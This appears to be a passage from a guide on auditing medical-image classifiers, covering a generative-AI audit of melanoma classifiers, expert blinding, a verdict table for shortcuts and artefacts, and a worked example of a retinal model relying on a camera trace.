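DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, some of whom had earlier exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models, audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless marks that resemble it: two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and three academic classifiers. Other developers refused to share their models. They reported the audit in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal in 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. All five classifiers performed poorly on 282 images that could not have been in their training data.

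For each classifier, the researchers trained one image generator on ordinary photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which dermatologists take through a magnifying instrument. Each generator produced two versions of a picture, one that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. Training each of the ten generators took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

Generators can also mislead an auditor. An earlier version of the technique compared altered images only with real images that had received the same prediction, so it could add anything that usually accompanies melanoma, whether or not the classifier used it. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on ordinary images and then put a red dot on every melanoma in the generator's training data. The older technique changed the dot, which would have wrongly suggested that the classifier used it, while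 their revised version left the dot unchanged.

For each classifier, two dermatologists, who appear to have been co-authors, separately examined pairs based on 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which version it had called malignant, and the researchers shuffled the order. The dermatologists chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the researchers then grouped these descriptions into a menu with space for new entries. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

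| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mark | More malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the mark | Usually more malignant | Sign of melanoma |
| Irregular pigment network | Three classifiers used it | Sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil over the mark | Mainly one classifier used it | Sign of melanoma |
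| Brown spots on nearby skin | Direction varied | Not in diagnostic guidelines, but may reflect sun exposure |
| Hair on nearby skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images | Not an established sign, but may indicate the part of the body |
| Prominent skin grooves nearby | More benign for two classifiers | Not an established sign, but may reflect age or the part of the body |
| Pinker skin or image | Direction varied | Probably lighting or colour balance |
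| Darker nearby skin | More malignant | Not an established sign; may be skin tone or lighting |

The researchers tested pinkness directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, give more benign predictions and Scanoma more malignant ones, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. In *More than skin deep*, an Allen School news article, DeGrave describes such effects of lighting as spurious associations that should not influence a diagnosis.

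The effect of darker skin is harder to interpret, because the generators may mix skin tone with lighting. It was most prominent in a classifier trained only on light skin. If the classifiers respond to skin tone itself, they may raise more false alarms for people with dark skin. Photographing the same people under different lights would help to separate skin tone from lighting.

The dermatologists' agreement with a classifier was a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

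κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. Two raters who agree 80% of the time when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.6. Scanoma had the highest kappa on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. Another classifier, ModelDerm, had a negative kappa on dermoscopic images, which means that it agreed with the dermatologists less often than chance would predict. It treated darker marks there as more benign, but its developers had never trained it on such images.

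Even some of the classifiers' mistakes made medical sense. Scanoma wrongly called one dark mark with an irregular network malignant, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a sample of it. In another case, Scanoma made the same mistake partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves.

This audit combined an intervention with careful expert judgement, and the differences between classifiers provided a partial cross-check. It did not establish whether hair or brown spots help with new patients. The frequency of an attribute also does not measure its importance, because frequency depends partly on how easily dermatologists notice the attribute.

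### Using experts without importing their bias

Most of these tests need expert judgement, which the two audits collected differently. Lang's panel discussed the attributes as a group, so members could raise possibilities that others had missed, but a confident member could also sway the rest. DeGrave's dermatologists worked separately and could not see each other's answers, which prevented them from swaying each other. An auditor can get both benefits by collecting separate written judgements before the group discussion.

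Experts should describe what changed before they learn which label it supports, because people can invent a reason for almost any feature. An auditor can also include some pairs that differ only in a feature the model ignores. If experts explain those as confidently as the others, their explanations deserve little weight.

Before seeing any results, they should also write down what they expect, including which features should matter, in which direction, and what would change their minds. In HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi warns that both AI and its explanations can anchor people's judgement. A written expectation keeps a record of what the expert thought beforehand. When the collarbones moved the score in the unexpected direction, the panel could learn from the mismatch because it had made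 a definite prediction.

Features that look sensible need the same tests as odd ones. *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification* (2026) describes models that use retinal images to detect kidney abnormalities and high HbA1c in people with type 2 diabetes. Heat maps and edits to separate regions both suggested that the models relied on the blood vessels. Most doctors would find this reassuring because diabetes damages small vessels. But high blood pressure also changes these vessels and often accompanies kidney disease, so the models might be detecting high blood pressure instead. The models also predicted HbA1c poorly, even though the features they used seemed sensible.

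Experts can only report what they notice and can put into words. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore miss patterns peculiar to AI, and blinding does not fix this.

### From test results to a verdict

The table assumes that the auditor has tried to change the feature, trace it and test the model in new conditions.

| Changing the feature | Likely origin | New conditions | Verdict |
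|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays the same, with no other cue compensating | Any | Not needed | Faulty explanation |
| Output changes | Hospital, treatment or selection of patients | Model follows the feature and gets the label wrong | Shortcut |
| Output changes | Camera, software or the model's own processing | Predictions hold only with the same equipment and settings | Artefact |
| Output changes | The patient's condition, with the link holding within each hospital and scanner | Predictions hold, and an experiment supports a mechanism | Sound but unfamiliar |
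| Output changes | Any | Any, but the law or the people affected rule out the feature | Forbidden |
| Output changes | Several possible origins | No available case separates them, or the results conflict | Undecided |

A feature can fall into more than one category. For example, a camera's trace is an artefact, and it is also a shortcut when a model uses it to predict disease at a hospital with a different camera. A suppressor, such as the weight of the empty jar, must keep its relation to the other feature in new conditions, rather than its relation to the label.

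A hypothetical model detects kidney disease from photographs of the retina. A faithful explanation shows that it uses a faint grain near the edge of the picture, which ophthalmologists consider irrelevant. Smoothing the grain lowers the model's scores, so the model does rely on it. The training hospital used two cameras but did not record which one took each photograph, so an auditor cannot trace the grain to determine whether it comes from one of the cameras.

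As before, imagine 36 models with odd features, of which 12 rely on a shortcut and 24 are sound. The model then does badly at a second hospital. Suppose that 9 of the 12 models with a shortcut would fail this test, as would 6 of the 24 sound ones, perhaps because the new patients are harder to diagnose. The probability of a shortcut is now

9 / (9 + 6) = 60%

If the model had passed, the probability would have fallen to 3 / (3 + 18), or 14%. As with odd features, the result depends on how often sound models fail the test.

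To check whether harder patients explain the failure, the auditor compares patients of similar age and health at the two hospitals, and the gap remains. Suppose it would remain for 8 of the 9 failing models that have a shortcut and 2 of the 6 failing models that are sound. The probability that this model has a shortcut then rises to 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%.

The second hospital still has both kinds of camera, so the auditor asks it to photograph 40 patients with both in a single day. The scores are 0.3 higher on average with one camera, for healthy and sick patients alike. Kidney disease can't have changed between the two photographs, so the camera must be affecting the score. Staff at the training hospital then recall that the kidney clinic always used that camera. The auditor concludes that the model is using the camera as a shortcut.

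### Reporting an undecided case

If the second hospital had owned only one camera, the auditor might have had to stop at 80%. The auditor should then report that the model relies on the grain, that its performance fell at a second hospital, and that the grain could come from either the camera or the retina. The report should also include the estimated probability, the assumptions behind it, and the test that would settle the question, which here is photographing the same patients with both cameras.

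The report should also list inconclusive tests and tests that nobody ran. Otherwise, readers may assume that the auditor ruled out a camera effect when the records were missing. If the experts disagreed, the report should include their separate judgements as well as any consensus.

In the meantime, the hospital still has to decide how to use the model. A wrong answer matters less if the model only prompts a cheap blood test than if it replaces one. The auditor can recommend limiting the model to the original hospital and cameras, with regular checks on patients for whom the grain and the blood test disagree. If the model is using the camera to recognize patients from the kidney clinic, this limit would not make it safe, because the model would still tend to miss kidney disease in everyone else.
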